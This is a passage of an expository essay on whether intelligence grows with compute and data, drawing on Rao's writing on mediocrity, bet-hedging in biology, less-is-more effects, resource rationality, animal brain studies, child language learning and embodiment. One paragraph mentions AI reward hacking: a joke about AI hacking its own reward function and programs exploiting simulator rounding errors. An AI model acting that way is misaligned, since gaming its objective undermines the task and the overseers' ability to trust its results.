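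These examples illustrate the idea, but they are weak evidence for it. The small gliders may have been as good at their own way of life as the big predators were at hunting, in which case they weren't holding back. Natural selection also can't preserve a feature because it will be useful millions of years later. Rao sees this difficulty and answers that spare material can already be present when circumstances change. That is plausible if the spare material takes few resources to maintain, but a surplus that takes many must provide some earlier benefit, or competitors without it will do better.

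Rao distinguishes mediocrity from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficer knows the standard and makes sure to meet it, while a mediocre performer is indifferent to it and learns which parts matter by breaking some and seeing what happens. Rao, a strict vegetarian, gives the example of restaurants. The staff of a good one find out what a vegetarian will eat and serve that. The staff of a mediocre one leave out the slices of meat, which any vegetarian would notice, but may make the soup with chicken stock.

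Satisficing fits the computational view easily, because a program can search until an option passes a test. Mediocrity seems harder to program because it involves no fixed test. But the mediocre cook is in effect weighing effort against the chance of a complaint, and a program could do that too. Rao finds a similar description too deliberate, since mediocre people drift into whatever is easiest without calculating. But computation doesn't have to be deliberate. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model without anyone thinking about each one.

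Rao also thinks computers can be mediocre, and quotes a joke by Joscha Bach that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. Some programs had already done something similar by exploiting rounding errors in a simulator to get energy from nowhere. One of Rao's readers, Peter Le Bek, replied that these programs weren't holding back at all. A mediocre person who found such a loophole wouldn't exploit it so aggressively, and a program that does will adapt badly once someone fixes the bug.

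*Superhistory, Not Superintelligence* (Rao, 2021) applies a similar idea to learning. Because people are fragile, they make cautious choices and fall into routines, so twenty years of life may provide only one year's worth of data, repeated twenty times. Rao calls this "a good survival strategy but not a wisdom-maximizing one." People who live more adventurously learn more but tend to die younger. AI systems face no direct pressure to survive, so they can explore far more.

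The critics are therefore right that the cautious person's ignorance is a worse result by one measure and part of a success by another. But Rao also accepts that more varied data would have made that person wiser, as the growth claim predicts, even if the person had a good reason to stay ignorant.

### Bet-hedging

Biologists have a more exact account of how holding back can be beneficial. Suppose a population of specialist plants and a population of generalist plants, each numbering 1,000, live where wet and dry years alternate. The specialists double in each wet year and fall to 30% of their number in each dry year. The generalists increase by 10% every year.

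| After | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 years | 600 | 1,210 |
| 10 years | 78 | 2,594 |
| 20 years | 6 | 6,727 |
| 30 years | fewer than 1 | 17,449 |

The specialists' yearly multipliers, 2.0 and 0.3, have an arithmetic mean of 1.15, which is higher than the generalists' 1.1. But as *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* explains, reproduction works by multiplication. Over two years, the specialists multiply by 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, so their population shrinks by 40%. The geometric mean, which is the steady yearly multiplier that would have the same effect, is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. Because that is below 1, the specialists die out.

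The arithmetic mean is even more misleading if each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, at random. Averaged over all possible histories, there would be about 16,400 specialists and 6,700 generalists after 20 years. Yet the specialists outnumber the generalists in only about 6% of those histories, the ones with at least 14 wet years. In a history with ten wet years and ten dry ones, six specialists are left.

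Bet-hedging means accepting lower average reproductive success in return for less variation between generations. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* distinguishes two forms. In conservative bet-hedging, an organism has traits that are slightly wrong for most conditions but disastrous in few. In diversified bet-hedging, it produces varied offspring, so that some will suit whatever conditions arrive. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes the classic example, in which desert plants spread the germination of their seeds over several years. A plant that does this has fewer descendants in a good year than it would if all its seeds had sprouted, but its lineage can survive a year that kills every seedling because some seeds are still in the ground.

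Cautious behavior is not always bet-hedging. According to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, researchers often misuse the term, which applies only when playing safe lowers an individual's expected success. A bird that avoids a rich feeding ground because of hawks may be doing what gives it the most offspring on average.

A higher geometric mean doesn't guarantee better odds of survival either. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals, each of which had a whole number of offspring. In one set, they kept the geometric mean at 0.95 and changed how much growth varied. More populations lasted 100 generations when growth varied more. A population that is shrinking in the long run may need a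 run of unusually good generations to last, so reducing variation can lower its odds of survival.

In another simulation, parents divided their offspring between a steady but slightly poor habitat and a richer one with frequent bad years. Average growth was highest when all the offspring went to the richer habitat, but dividing them gave the population a better chance of survival. The best division depended on how many generations ahead Okabe and colleagues looked.

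Holding back also loses when conditions are stable. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* notes that generalists are at a disadvantage in such conditions because their average success is lower. After ten wet years in a row, the specialists in the example would outnumber the generalists by nearly 400 to 1. When wet and dry years come in random order, the generalists grow faster in the long run only if more than about 32% of years are dry.

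Two of Rao's readers made this objection to the 2018 essay. Jay called mediocrity a gamble that the environment will change, and Blissex added that specialists may wipe out generalists before it does. Five wet years in a row would give the specialists a lead of about 20 to 1. If both kinds of plant need the same ground, there may be no generalists left to benefit from the drought.

Bet-hedging also depends on a shortage of information. *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode* describes it as an adaptation to environments that offer no reliable cues about the future. A plant that could forecast the weather would do better by doubling in wet years and leaving all its seeds in the ground in dry ones. If the seeds stayed viable, its numbers would double every two years, while the generalists' would grow by 21%. So the generalists' strategy suits an organism that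 lacks certain data, but the organism would still benefit from those data if it could get them easily.

### When knowing less gives better answers

Bet-hedgers do worse by one measure and better by another. In a less-is-more effect, people who know less do better on the same test, which seems to contradict the growth claim directly. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain how a rule of thumb they call the recognition heuristic can produce this effect. The rule is that someone who has heard of only one of two cities should guess that it is the larger one.

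The rule works because newspapers write more about large cities, and people tend to have heard of the places that newspapers write about. Among German cities with more than 100,000 people, population correlated 0.70 with the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles about the city, which in turn correlated 0.79 with how many Chicago residents recognized it.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. Each question asks which of two cities has more people. The youngest sister has heard of none of them, so she guesses. The oldest has heard of them all and relies on what else she knows, which gives her the right answer 60% of the time (her knowledge validity). The middle sister has heard of 50 cities. When one of these is paired with a city she hasn't heard of, the one she recognizes is larger in 80% of the possible pairs (her recognition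 validity). When she recognizes both cities, she does as well as the oldest sister.

| What the middle sister recognizes | Pairs | Chance of being right | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Both cities | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| Neither city | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| **All pairs** | **4,950** | **68%** | **3,347.5** |

So she scores about 68%, the oldest 60% and the youngest 50%. For someone who recognizes n of N objects, with recognition validity α and knowledge validity β, the general formula is:

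accuracy = [2n(N − n)α + n(n − 1)β + ½(N − n)(N − n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

If α and β stay the same as n changes, knowing some of the objects can beat knowing all of them only when α is greater than β. For example, if the sisters' knowledge validity were also 80%, the middle one would score 73% and the oldest 80%.

The effect is harder to find in real people. In one experiment, 52 students at the University of Chicago compared pairs of large American cities and pairs of large German ones. They had heard of only about half the German cities, yet they got 71.4% of the German questions right and 71.1% of the American ones. The difference is too small to show that ignorance helped, but it is surprising that knowing far more about their own country gave them no advantage.

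In another experiment, 16 people in Munich took tests on American cities over four weeks and saw the same unfamiliar names repeatedly. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The rate at which they chose a new name over a city they had already known rose from 9.6% to 17.2%, apparently because the new names had begun to feel familiar. The study was small, and the participants hadn't learned anything about the cities' populations. Their familiarity with the new names came from the laboratory, so it is more like corrupted data than additional knowledge.

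Goldstein and Gigerenzer have better evidence that people use the heuristic. They taught 21 students that German cities with major-league soccer teams tend to be large, and that certain familiar cities had no such team. The students then had to judge which was larger, one of those cities or one they had never heard of. What they had just learned favored the unfamiliar city, but they chose the familiar one in 273 of 296 cases. In a later review, *The recognition heuristic* (2011), Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that many people follow the rule consistently even when other clues contradict it. That may be true, but people can follow the rule without benefiting from knowing less.

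Critics doubt that the benefit is large or common. Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, calculates that the effect averages only one or two percentage points where theory predicts it. Katsikopoulos also finds flaws in the existing tests, including those that seem to count against the effect. One flaw is the assumption that people recognize everything they have come across before.

Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, examined ten data sets in which recognition was a better guide, on average, than further knowledge. Some showed signs of a less-is-more effect and others didn't. One reason is that the accuracy of recognition (α) and of further knowledge (β) can vary with the number of objects people recognize. In most of the data sets, people who recognized more objects also had more accurate further knowledge, which made up for having fewer chances to use the recognition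 heuristic. When laypeople forecast matches in the 2004 European soccer championship, the most accurate were those who had heard of all or nearly all the teams. *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* also finds that the accuracy of recognition changes systematically with the number of cities people recognize.

*A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* questions whether results from comparing cities apply to situations with more radical uncertainty. Choosing a career is very different from taking a test with two options and a known right answer.

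The cause of the effect matters more here than its size. Katsikopoulos explains that extra information can reduce accuracy because it changes the method people use. The oldest sister scores lower because she replaces a good clue with a worse one, not because she has too much information. She could match the middle sister by noting which 50 cities come up most often in conversation and choosing those. Her lower score is therefore a real fault, which she could fix by making better use of the data she already has.

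### Bias and variance

Ignoring data can also be the right choice because of what statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance measures how much the estimates change from one sample to another. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance.

Suppose the restaurants in a town have an average rating of 6 out of 10, and a new restaurant deserves a 7, the average it would get if everyone rated it. Individual ratings of it have a variance of 4. A single customer's rating is an unbiased estimate of the 7, so its expected squared error is also 4. Another estimate is the midpoint between that rating and the town's average. The midpoint is 6.5 on average, so it has a bias of 0.5, but its variance is only 1, because halving the spread of the ratings divides their variance by four.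 Its expected squared error is therefore 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, much less than 4.

| Number of ratings | Error using their average | Error going halfway to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Discounting the ratings helps when there are few of them but hurts when there are many. A better rule would give the ratings more weight as they accumulate, and its expected error would fall with each new rating.

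The trade-off may be one reason simple rules do well in decision research. Goldstein and Gigerenzer mention one called Take The Best, which checks clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favors either city. They report that it is about as accurate on the city task as multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues together. A rule that estimates fewer quantities usually has less variance, which can make up for the clues it ignores.

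So step 3 is wrong if it implies that using all the data is always better. But the growth claim still holds, because a method that suits the amount of data improves as the data grow. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses this difference to explain how people and machines learn. People get roughly a fixed amount of data, so they need good inductive biases. Early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived. AI developers can usually get more data, and often find that easier than designing a good bias. Griffiths calculates that someone talking nonstop would need more than 5,000 years to produce as much text as GPT-3 trained on.

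### Resource rationality

Thinking also takes time and computation. Griffiths and another psychologist, Falk Lieder, developed an account of good decisions called resource rationality, in which the best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of those resources.

For example, suppose a shopper will gain $10 by choosing the better of two products, and values time at 20 cents a minute.

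| Thinking time | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected gain | Cost of time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70% | $7.00 | $0.20 | $6.80 |
| 5 minutes | 80% | $8.00 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 30 minutes | 85% | $8.50 | $6.00 | $2.50 |

The shopper should stop after five minutes and accept a 20% chance of choosing wrongly. If $1,000 were at stake, half an hour of thought would be worth it. A psychologist who recorded only the wrong choices might conclude that the shopper reasons badly.

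Griffiths gives the example of Rubik's Cube. With a great deal of computation, researchers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves. But those solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table, while the fastest human solvers use methods that fit in a short booklet and take around 50 moves. Their result is worse if we count moves, but it is very good for someone who has to remember the method.

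People break problems into subgoals, such as completing one side of a Rubik's Cube first. Griffiths argues that they do this because their computation is limited, and that intelligence doesn't require it. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they could see no subgoal behind them. Machines without human limits may therefore be intelligent without showing the familiar signs of it, though Griffiths expects their intelligence to have a different "flavor."

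But finding the best strategy also takes computation. The shopper would need to know beforehand how much five minutes of thought would help. Griffiths describes a field called rational meta-reasoning, which studies how an ideal reasoner would decide how to think. Real people can't work that out for every choice, so evolution and experience must supply most of the answer.

### Does the computational view survive?

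A defender of the computational view can reply that these cases use the wrong objective or leave out a limited resource. The specialist plants do better on average yearly growth, but the generalists do better on long-run growth. Similarly, the cube solver's 50 moves look wasteful only if we ignore the extra memory that a shorter solution would need.

Rao's own examples often support this reply. In *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation*, an interview with Sheffield, Rao describes research on competitive swimmers. Those who reach the Olympics typically don't chase records at lower levels. Once they are winning consistently, they experiment with new techniques and coaches, and then move up to a level where they are average again. For a while, they accept worse results than they could get so that they can do better later, as AIXI would.

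The reply defends the description claim well. The claim that intelligence is computation over data doesn't specify an objective, so step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A system may score lower on one measure because it is computing well toward a different objective. The reply doesn't apply to the oldest sister, since her objective was right and no cost was missing. But her case doesn't help the critics either, because her lower score was a fault.

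If defenders of this reply may choose the objective after seeing the behavior, they can call any behavior a success. Leike and Hutter proved something very similar, that even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on some version of the Legg-Hutter measure. To make a testable claim, a defender has to state the objective and the trade-offs first, then predict what the creature will do.

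Biologists can test the claim that a worse result is not a fault, but they must first specify what counts as success and over how many generations. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* notes that behavioral ecologists usually look for behavior that maximizes an average within one generation, such as energy gained per hour, while work on bet-hedging looks across many generations. The same behavior can be a mistake under one approach and the best strategy under the other. Even "survival" is too vague, because the results of Okabe and colleagues depend on the number of generations. An explanation that specifies all this can be shown to be wrong. If delaying germination turned out not to reduce the variation in a plant's success, for example, bet-hedging would not explain the delay.

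The defender has a harder time accounting for reserves against events that nobody has thought of. In *Computing as an Infinite Game*, Rao calls mediocrity a rational response to environments without limits. The shopper can compare the value of five minutes with the value of thirty, but nobody can calculate the right reserve for an event they haven't foreseen. In theory, an agent could weigh every computable possibility, as AIXI does, but no real computer can. A designer can still tell a system to keep something in reserve, but that is a judgment about the world that more computation may not improve much. Organisms are no better at foreseeing the unknown, but they inherit whatever reserves happened to help their ancestors.

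More compute and data usually improve a system's results on its objective, but better results don't mean that the objective is right or that it accounts for every downside.

The sufficiency claim is mostly unaffected, because AGI requires a system to match a typical person, not to be the best at anything. In 2018, Rao thought that mediocrity was exactly what was hard for computers. In *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing*, written two days after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, Rao said that computers had now matched mediocre people at writing. Rao also argued that matching mediocre people is the right standard for open-ended work, and that it is harder than beating champions at chess or Go. So a leading advocate of mediocrity described a scaled-up language model as a success by that standard.

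In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), Rao still rejects the idea of AGI, saying that it isn't a well-posed concept and that clever people overrate cleverness. Rao suggests that someone who became twice as smart might be disappointed not to be twice as successful. The evidence Rao gives, the unimpressive lives of some people with record IQs, is anecdotal. Biologists can test the link between intelligence and success more rigorously in animals, by measuring the disadvantages of learning and whether better learners live longer.

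## Brain size, learning and survival in animals and people

An animal's brain and experience are the nearest counterparts to a model's compute and training data. If the growth claim holds in biology, species with larger brains should be better at solving unfamiliar problems. They generally are, but the results depend on the problem and on how researchers measure the brain.

### Tests across species

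*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes two self-control tests that MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species in a study published in 2014. In the A-not-B test, an animal learns that food is always in one particular container out of several. On the last trial it watches the food being moved to another container, and it fails if it still searches the old one. In the cylinder test, the animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching around to the side. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' success on the tests, while the size of its social groups predicted it poorly.

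*Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites a similar result for problem solving in 39 species of carnivore. Researchers gave 140 zoo animals a steel mesh box with food inside, and 49 opened it. Species with larger brains for their body mass did better, and chance alone would produce so strong a link about 1% of the time. Neither absolute brain volume by itself nor manual dexterity significantly predicted success. Nine of the 13 bears opened the box, and none of the five mongooses did. But only six of the 25 animals from the dog family succeeded, although their brains are about as large for their bodies as those of bears.

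So the two experiments support different versions of the growth claim. Absolute size is closer to a measure of compute. Relative size makes sense if a big body needs extra neurons just to run it, but it gives some strange rankings. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an elephant's brain is 1.3 times as large as its body mass would predict, which puts elephants level with squirrels. Capuchin monkeys rank above the great apes, even though great apes are more flexible thinkers.

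The results also depend on the choice of test. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalyzed the 2014 results and found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B test. Among non-primates, brain size was linked to scores on the cylinder test but not the A-not-B test. They also looked at five tasks that another team had used to measure self-control in primates. The scores fell into two separate clusters, so the tasks probably don't all measure the same ability.

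Comparisons between species have other weaknesses that larger samples would not fix. Close relatives resemble each other in many ways, so 13 species of cat don't provide 13 independent tests. An animal may also fail a test because it sees poorly or fears the apparatus. Some researchers avoid apparatus by counting published reports of wild birds trying new foods or feeding techniques. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* notes that large surveys of this kind have linked innovation to relative brain size. Yet *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found a correlation of only −0.05 between innovation and brain size among 144 species that people had introduced to new regions.

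### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks brain size is the wrong measure because neurons are packed much more tightly in some brains than in others. She grinds brain tissue into a uniform suspension, stains the cell nuclei, counts them in small samples under a microscope and estimates the total from those counts.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
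|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

People come first in the last column, with about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans. The human brain seems otherwise unexceptional by these measures. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. This is the best support from biology for the growth claim. If human ability comes from having more of what other primates have, a large increase in scale, with little change of design, produced the most capable animal on earth.

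Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that ability increases with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. But an elephant has 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum, so by that count it should far outperform a person. She and her colleagues concluded that only the cortex matters, and suggested that the extra neurons serve the trunk or low-frequency communication. This is reasonable, but they narrowed the hypothesis after seeing the result, so the elephant can't count as an independent test of it.

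Whales may have more cortical neurons than people, but the estimates conflict. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology, which estimates totals from tissue samples. They found that long-finned pilot whales have over 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, which is more than any other mammal studied, including people. Herculano-Houzel's group predicts about 3 billion. To test that prediction on a related animal, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, counted the cells in half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. They got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where stereology had given 12.8 billion for the same species. They suspect that the earlier teams sampled too little tissue. They may be right, but one brain is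 weak evidence for settling a fourfold disagreement, and nobody can be sure that people have the most cortical neurons until both methods give similar answers for the same whales.

Neuron counts are also uncertain for people. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. In each study, the count varied about twofold or more between individuals. If neuron number largely determined ability, such differences should affect ability greatly. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence within species as equivocal. In people, indirect measures of neuron number are moderately linked to test performance, and the link differs markedly between the sexes.

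### Capable animals with small brains

Crows and ravens do better than their brain size would suggest. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the three species did as well on the cylinder test, a measure of motor self-regulation, as apes with far larger brains. Their densely packed neurons explain part of this. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. But a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, so even at twice the density the raven has far fewer neurons. The cylinder test may be too easy to show a difference between the two species.

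Insects are harder to reconcile with the growth claim. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that a worker honeybee's brain has about 810,000 neurons, more than half of them devoted to vision. In one tiny species of wasp, only 215 of the brain's neurons have a nucleus, yet insects of this size still fly, mate and search for hosts. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* says that large mammals, with brains a million times the size of an insect's, have repertoires of behavior "not much bigger than insects." Much of the extra tissue may control more muscle, sharpen the senses and store more memories. A count of behaviors also doesn't measure how difficult each one is.

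Yet the same paper found that bees with larger brains learn better. Similarly, Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that absolute brain size predicts self-control among birds, even though birds as a group match primates with much larger brains. The growth claim therefore holds best among animals built on a similar plan, and poorly between groups with different plans. Scaling laws in AI likewise hold only for a fixed method.

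### What better learning costs

Breeding experiments can show how better learning affects the rest of an animal's life. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavored jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later offered both jellies without quinine. Flies that had learned from the bitter taste still avoided the flavor that had contained it, and Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation from eggs laid on the other flavor. Within about 20 generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary flies.

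In 2003, Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was scarce, larvae from the better-learning lines competed less well against a rival strain. The larvae didn't have to learn anything in this test, so having the ability put them at a disadvantage even when they didn't use it. Joep Burger, Kawecki and colleagues found in 2008 that the better learners also had lifespans about 15% shorter. They then tested flies that other researchers had bred for long life, and these were about 40% worse at learning when young. Since the trade-off appeared both in flies bred for learning and in flies bred for long life, the first result is less likely to have been an accident of breeding.

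Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains differed by about 9%. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell apart cards with different numbers of symbols, but the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that one learning test was weak evidence of better cognition in general. In later experiments by Kotrschal's group, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones in streams with a predatory fish, but large-brained males did not. The group also found that large-brained guppies died younger in laboratory tanks without predators.

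Studies have not found the link between neuron count and ability in every species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports evidence for it in the guppies bred for brain size, but a study of laboratory mice did not find it.

### Why natural selection doesn't maximize intelligence

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, and a clever animal can leave fewer. Suppose a large-brained guppy has 81 young for every 100 that a small-brained one has, and the two are otherwise alike. Her young must be about 23% more likely to survive and breed for her to leave as many descendants. They might be in a stream full of predators, but probably not in a safe pond, where smaller brains would then spread.

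*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* points to the demands of big brains to explain why they are so rare despite their seemingly obvious advantages. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a similar energy demand limits the number of neurons in other apes, and that our ancestors overcame this limit.

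Animals can also survive the same danger in different ways. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* compared 2,062 bird species and found that those in places with harsh, unpredictable winters tend to have either large brains or small ones. The large-brained birds can look for new food when the usual supply fails, while the small-brained ones have large bodies, eat tough plant matter that is available all year, and breed fast enough to recover from heavy losses. Evolution produces intelligence where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, for example when a bird reaches unfamiliar country. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found that innovative species were more likely to establish themselves after people introduced them.

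These results count against the simplest form of the survival account. If intelligence were the capacity to survive and reproduce, Mery and Kawecki's flies would have become more intelligent in the breeding experiment, where learning determined which eggs survived, and less intelligent in a crowded dish with little food. This would be true even if their ability to learn the taste of a jelly had stayed the same. The small-brained birds would also count as highly intelligent because their strong gut helps them survive.

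A defender can adopt the narrower definition in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which describes intelligence broadly as adaptive behavior that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. This rules out the gut, because digestion isn't behavior. But the flies still show that learning well and surviving well don't always go together, so a definition that requires both has to account for animals that gain one at the expense of the other. The evidence fits a more modest view, that survival explains why animals have the abilities they do. Explaining why something exists doesn't have to define it. For example, the heart exists because it kept our ancestors alive, but its function is to pump blood.

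### How much language a child needs

People differ from language models most clearly in how little data they need. By common estimates, a child hears 2 million to 7 million words a year. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, therefore allows entrants 100 million words, roughly the most that a 13-year-old is likely to have heard. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 130 million tokens.

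| Learner | Tokens | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|
| Child, to age 13 | up to 130 million | 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | about 11,000 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | about 115,000 |

The comparison somewhat understates what the models learn. Llama 3 learned English grammar, law, programming and many other languages from its text, and no 13-year-old knows as many facts. Better methods also close part of the gap. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and understanding than some models trained on trillions of words, though the entries made many passes through the same text.

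A child may use less data than a language model but a similar amount of computation. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unsigned 2024 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020, guesses that the brain performs about 10^15 operations for each token of experience, compared with about 10^11 for training a language model. At that rate, 130 million tokens would take about 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of the compute used for Chinchilla. The figure for the brain is extremely uncertain, and much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language. Still, the idea that a learner can make up for scarce data by doing more computation on each piece fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss.

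### Did evolution do the training?

François Chollet and Yann LeCun, two AI researchers, say that comparing the number of words children and language models learn from ignores what children inherit through evolution. In their view, babies are born with a basic grasp of objects, numbers and other people's goals, and perhaps of syntax. A language model starts with random numbers and has to learn all of this from text.

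The 2024 essay rejects this explanation for several reasons. Language is at most about two million years old, so evolution has had little time to build in much that is specific to it. People also learn things that evolution could not have prepared them for, such as programming and the theory of relativity. And the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The essay puts the genetic difference available for language at 8 megabytes at most, so storing a network the size of GPT-3 in it would require shrinking the network 22,000-fold. In an experiment that imitated this process, researchers compressed a trained network up to 361-fold and used the result as the starting point for new training. Before it had seen any data, the new network performed much better than one started in the usual way, but after training it was no better.

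The argument about size works well against the idea that children are born knowing a language, but less well against inborn knowledge of objects and people, because that knowledge could be far older than language and draw on the whole genome of about 750 megabytes. The experiment may even help Chollet and LeCun, because a head start that disappears after a great deal of training could still be very useful to a child who will hear only 100 million words, even though it is of no use to a company with trillions of tokens.

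The essay makes a better point when it compares the genome to the code that trains a model rather than to the trained model. Evolution could not store what our ancestors saw and heard in the genome, so it had to produce a good way of learning. If that is right, evolution mostly gave people algorithmic efficiency. Training with present methods on more text would not provide that efficiency, although a company could use its compute to search for better methods, as evolution in effect did. Since the typical-person standard for AGI doesn't require a system to learn the way a child does, the difference in efficiency matters most for tasks where data are scarce, such as learning how one particular office works.

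### What culture supplies

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe much of their ability to what they learn from one another. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on an AI forum, applies Henrich's case to AI. It cites Arctic explorers who starved or froze where the Inuit lived comfortably. The explorers were intelligent enough, but nobody had taught them to build igloos or hunt the local animals. Hardly anyone would invent even counting on their own, and Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years without finding a better system. The essay concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that people pull ahead because they copy one another constantly.

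Experiments support part of this. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave many tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did about twice as well on tests of learning from others, communicating and reading intentions. Even insects can learn more by copying than they can alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, bees had to open a puzzle box in two steps. Bees without a teacher didn't work it out, but some learned it from bees that the researchers had trained.

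Chimpanzees raised in human homes hear a great deal of language but have never come close to a child's command of it. The essay's answer would be that they lack the human drive to imitate. That may be part of the reason, but the ability to absorb a culture also varies between individuals and is very valuable. The essay also cites scaling laws to explain the growth of the human brain, since larger networks learn more from the same data. If so, brain size mattered after all. Culture and individual ability probably multiply each other's effects, because a good idea is more useful to a brain that can learn it.

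Henrich's argument partly supports the scaling view and partly counts against it. Language models train on the written record of culture, so they start with the results of thousands of years of trial and error. This helps explain how they can hold so much knowledge despite learning so inefficiently. But if culture advances through trial and error, a model trained on that record will need new trials to go much beyond it. *Limits to Learning* accepts that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go in days, and attributes this to self-play, which gave it almost unlimited data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also went beyond the written record, in another field where a computer can check each attempt. But someone still has to test a new drug or rocket in the physical world to find out whether it works.

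## Experiments on bodies, senses and robots

The embodied account holds that sensing and acting matter for intelligence in general, not just for tasks like testing drugs and rockets. Its supporters have defended stronger and weaker versions, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

### Brooks and three claims about bodies

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described robots that ran several simple processes at once, each linking sensors to motors. Most AI systems of the time instead turned camera images into a central symbolic description, used it to make a plan, and then carried the plan out. Brooks's robots had no such description. In an early robot, one process steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. The robot could head across a room without a map because the first process kept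 it from hitting things on the way. Robots of this kind ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

Brooks said that a robot may contain "partial models of the world" and dismissed as invalid the criticism that he rejected internal models altogether. A historical study, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes the passage. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), names situatedness and embodiment as two cornerstones of the approach. Situatedness means that a robot responds to its actual surroundings instead of an abstract description of them. Embodiment means that it has a body, so its actions immediately change what it senses.

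Three different claims often go under the name of embodiment:

- **A body helps.** It makes some abilities easier to learn or use.
- **A body is needed to acquire intelligence.** A system that never had one could not become generally intelligent.
- **A body is part of intelligence.** The intelligent thing is the brain and body working together in their surroundings, and software alone can't be intelligent.

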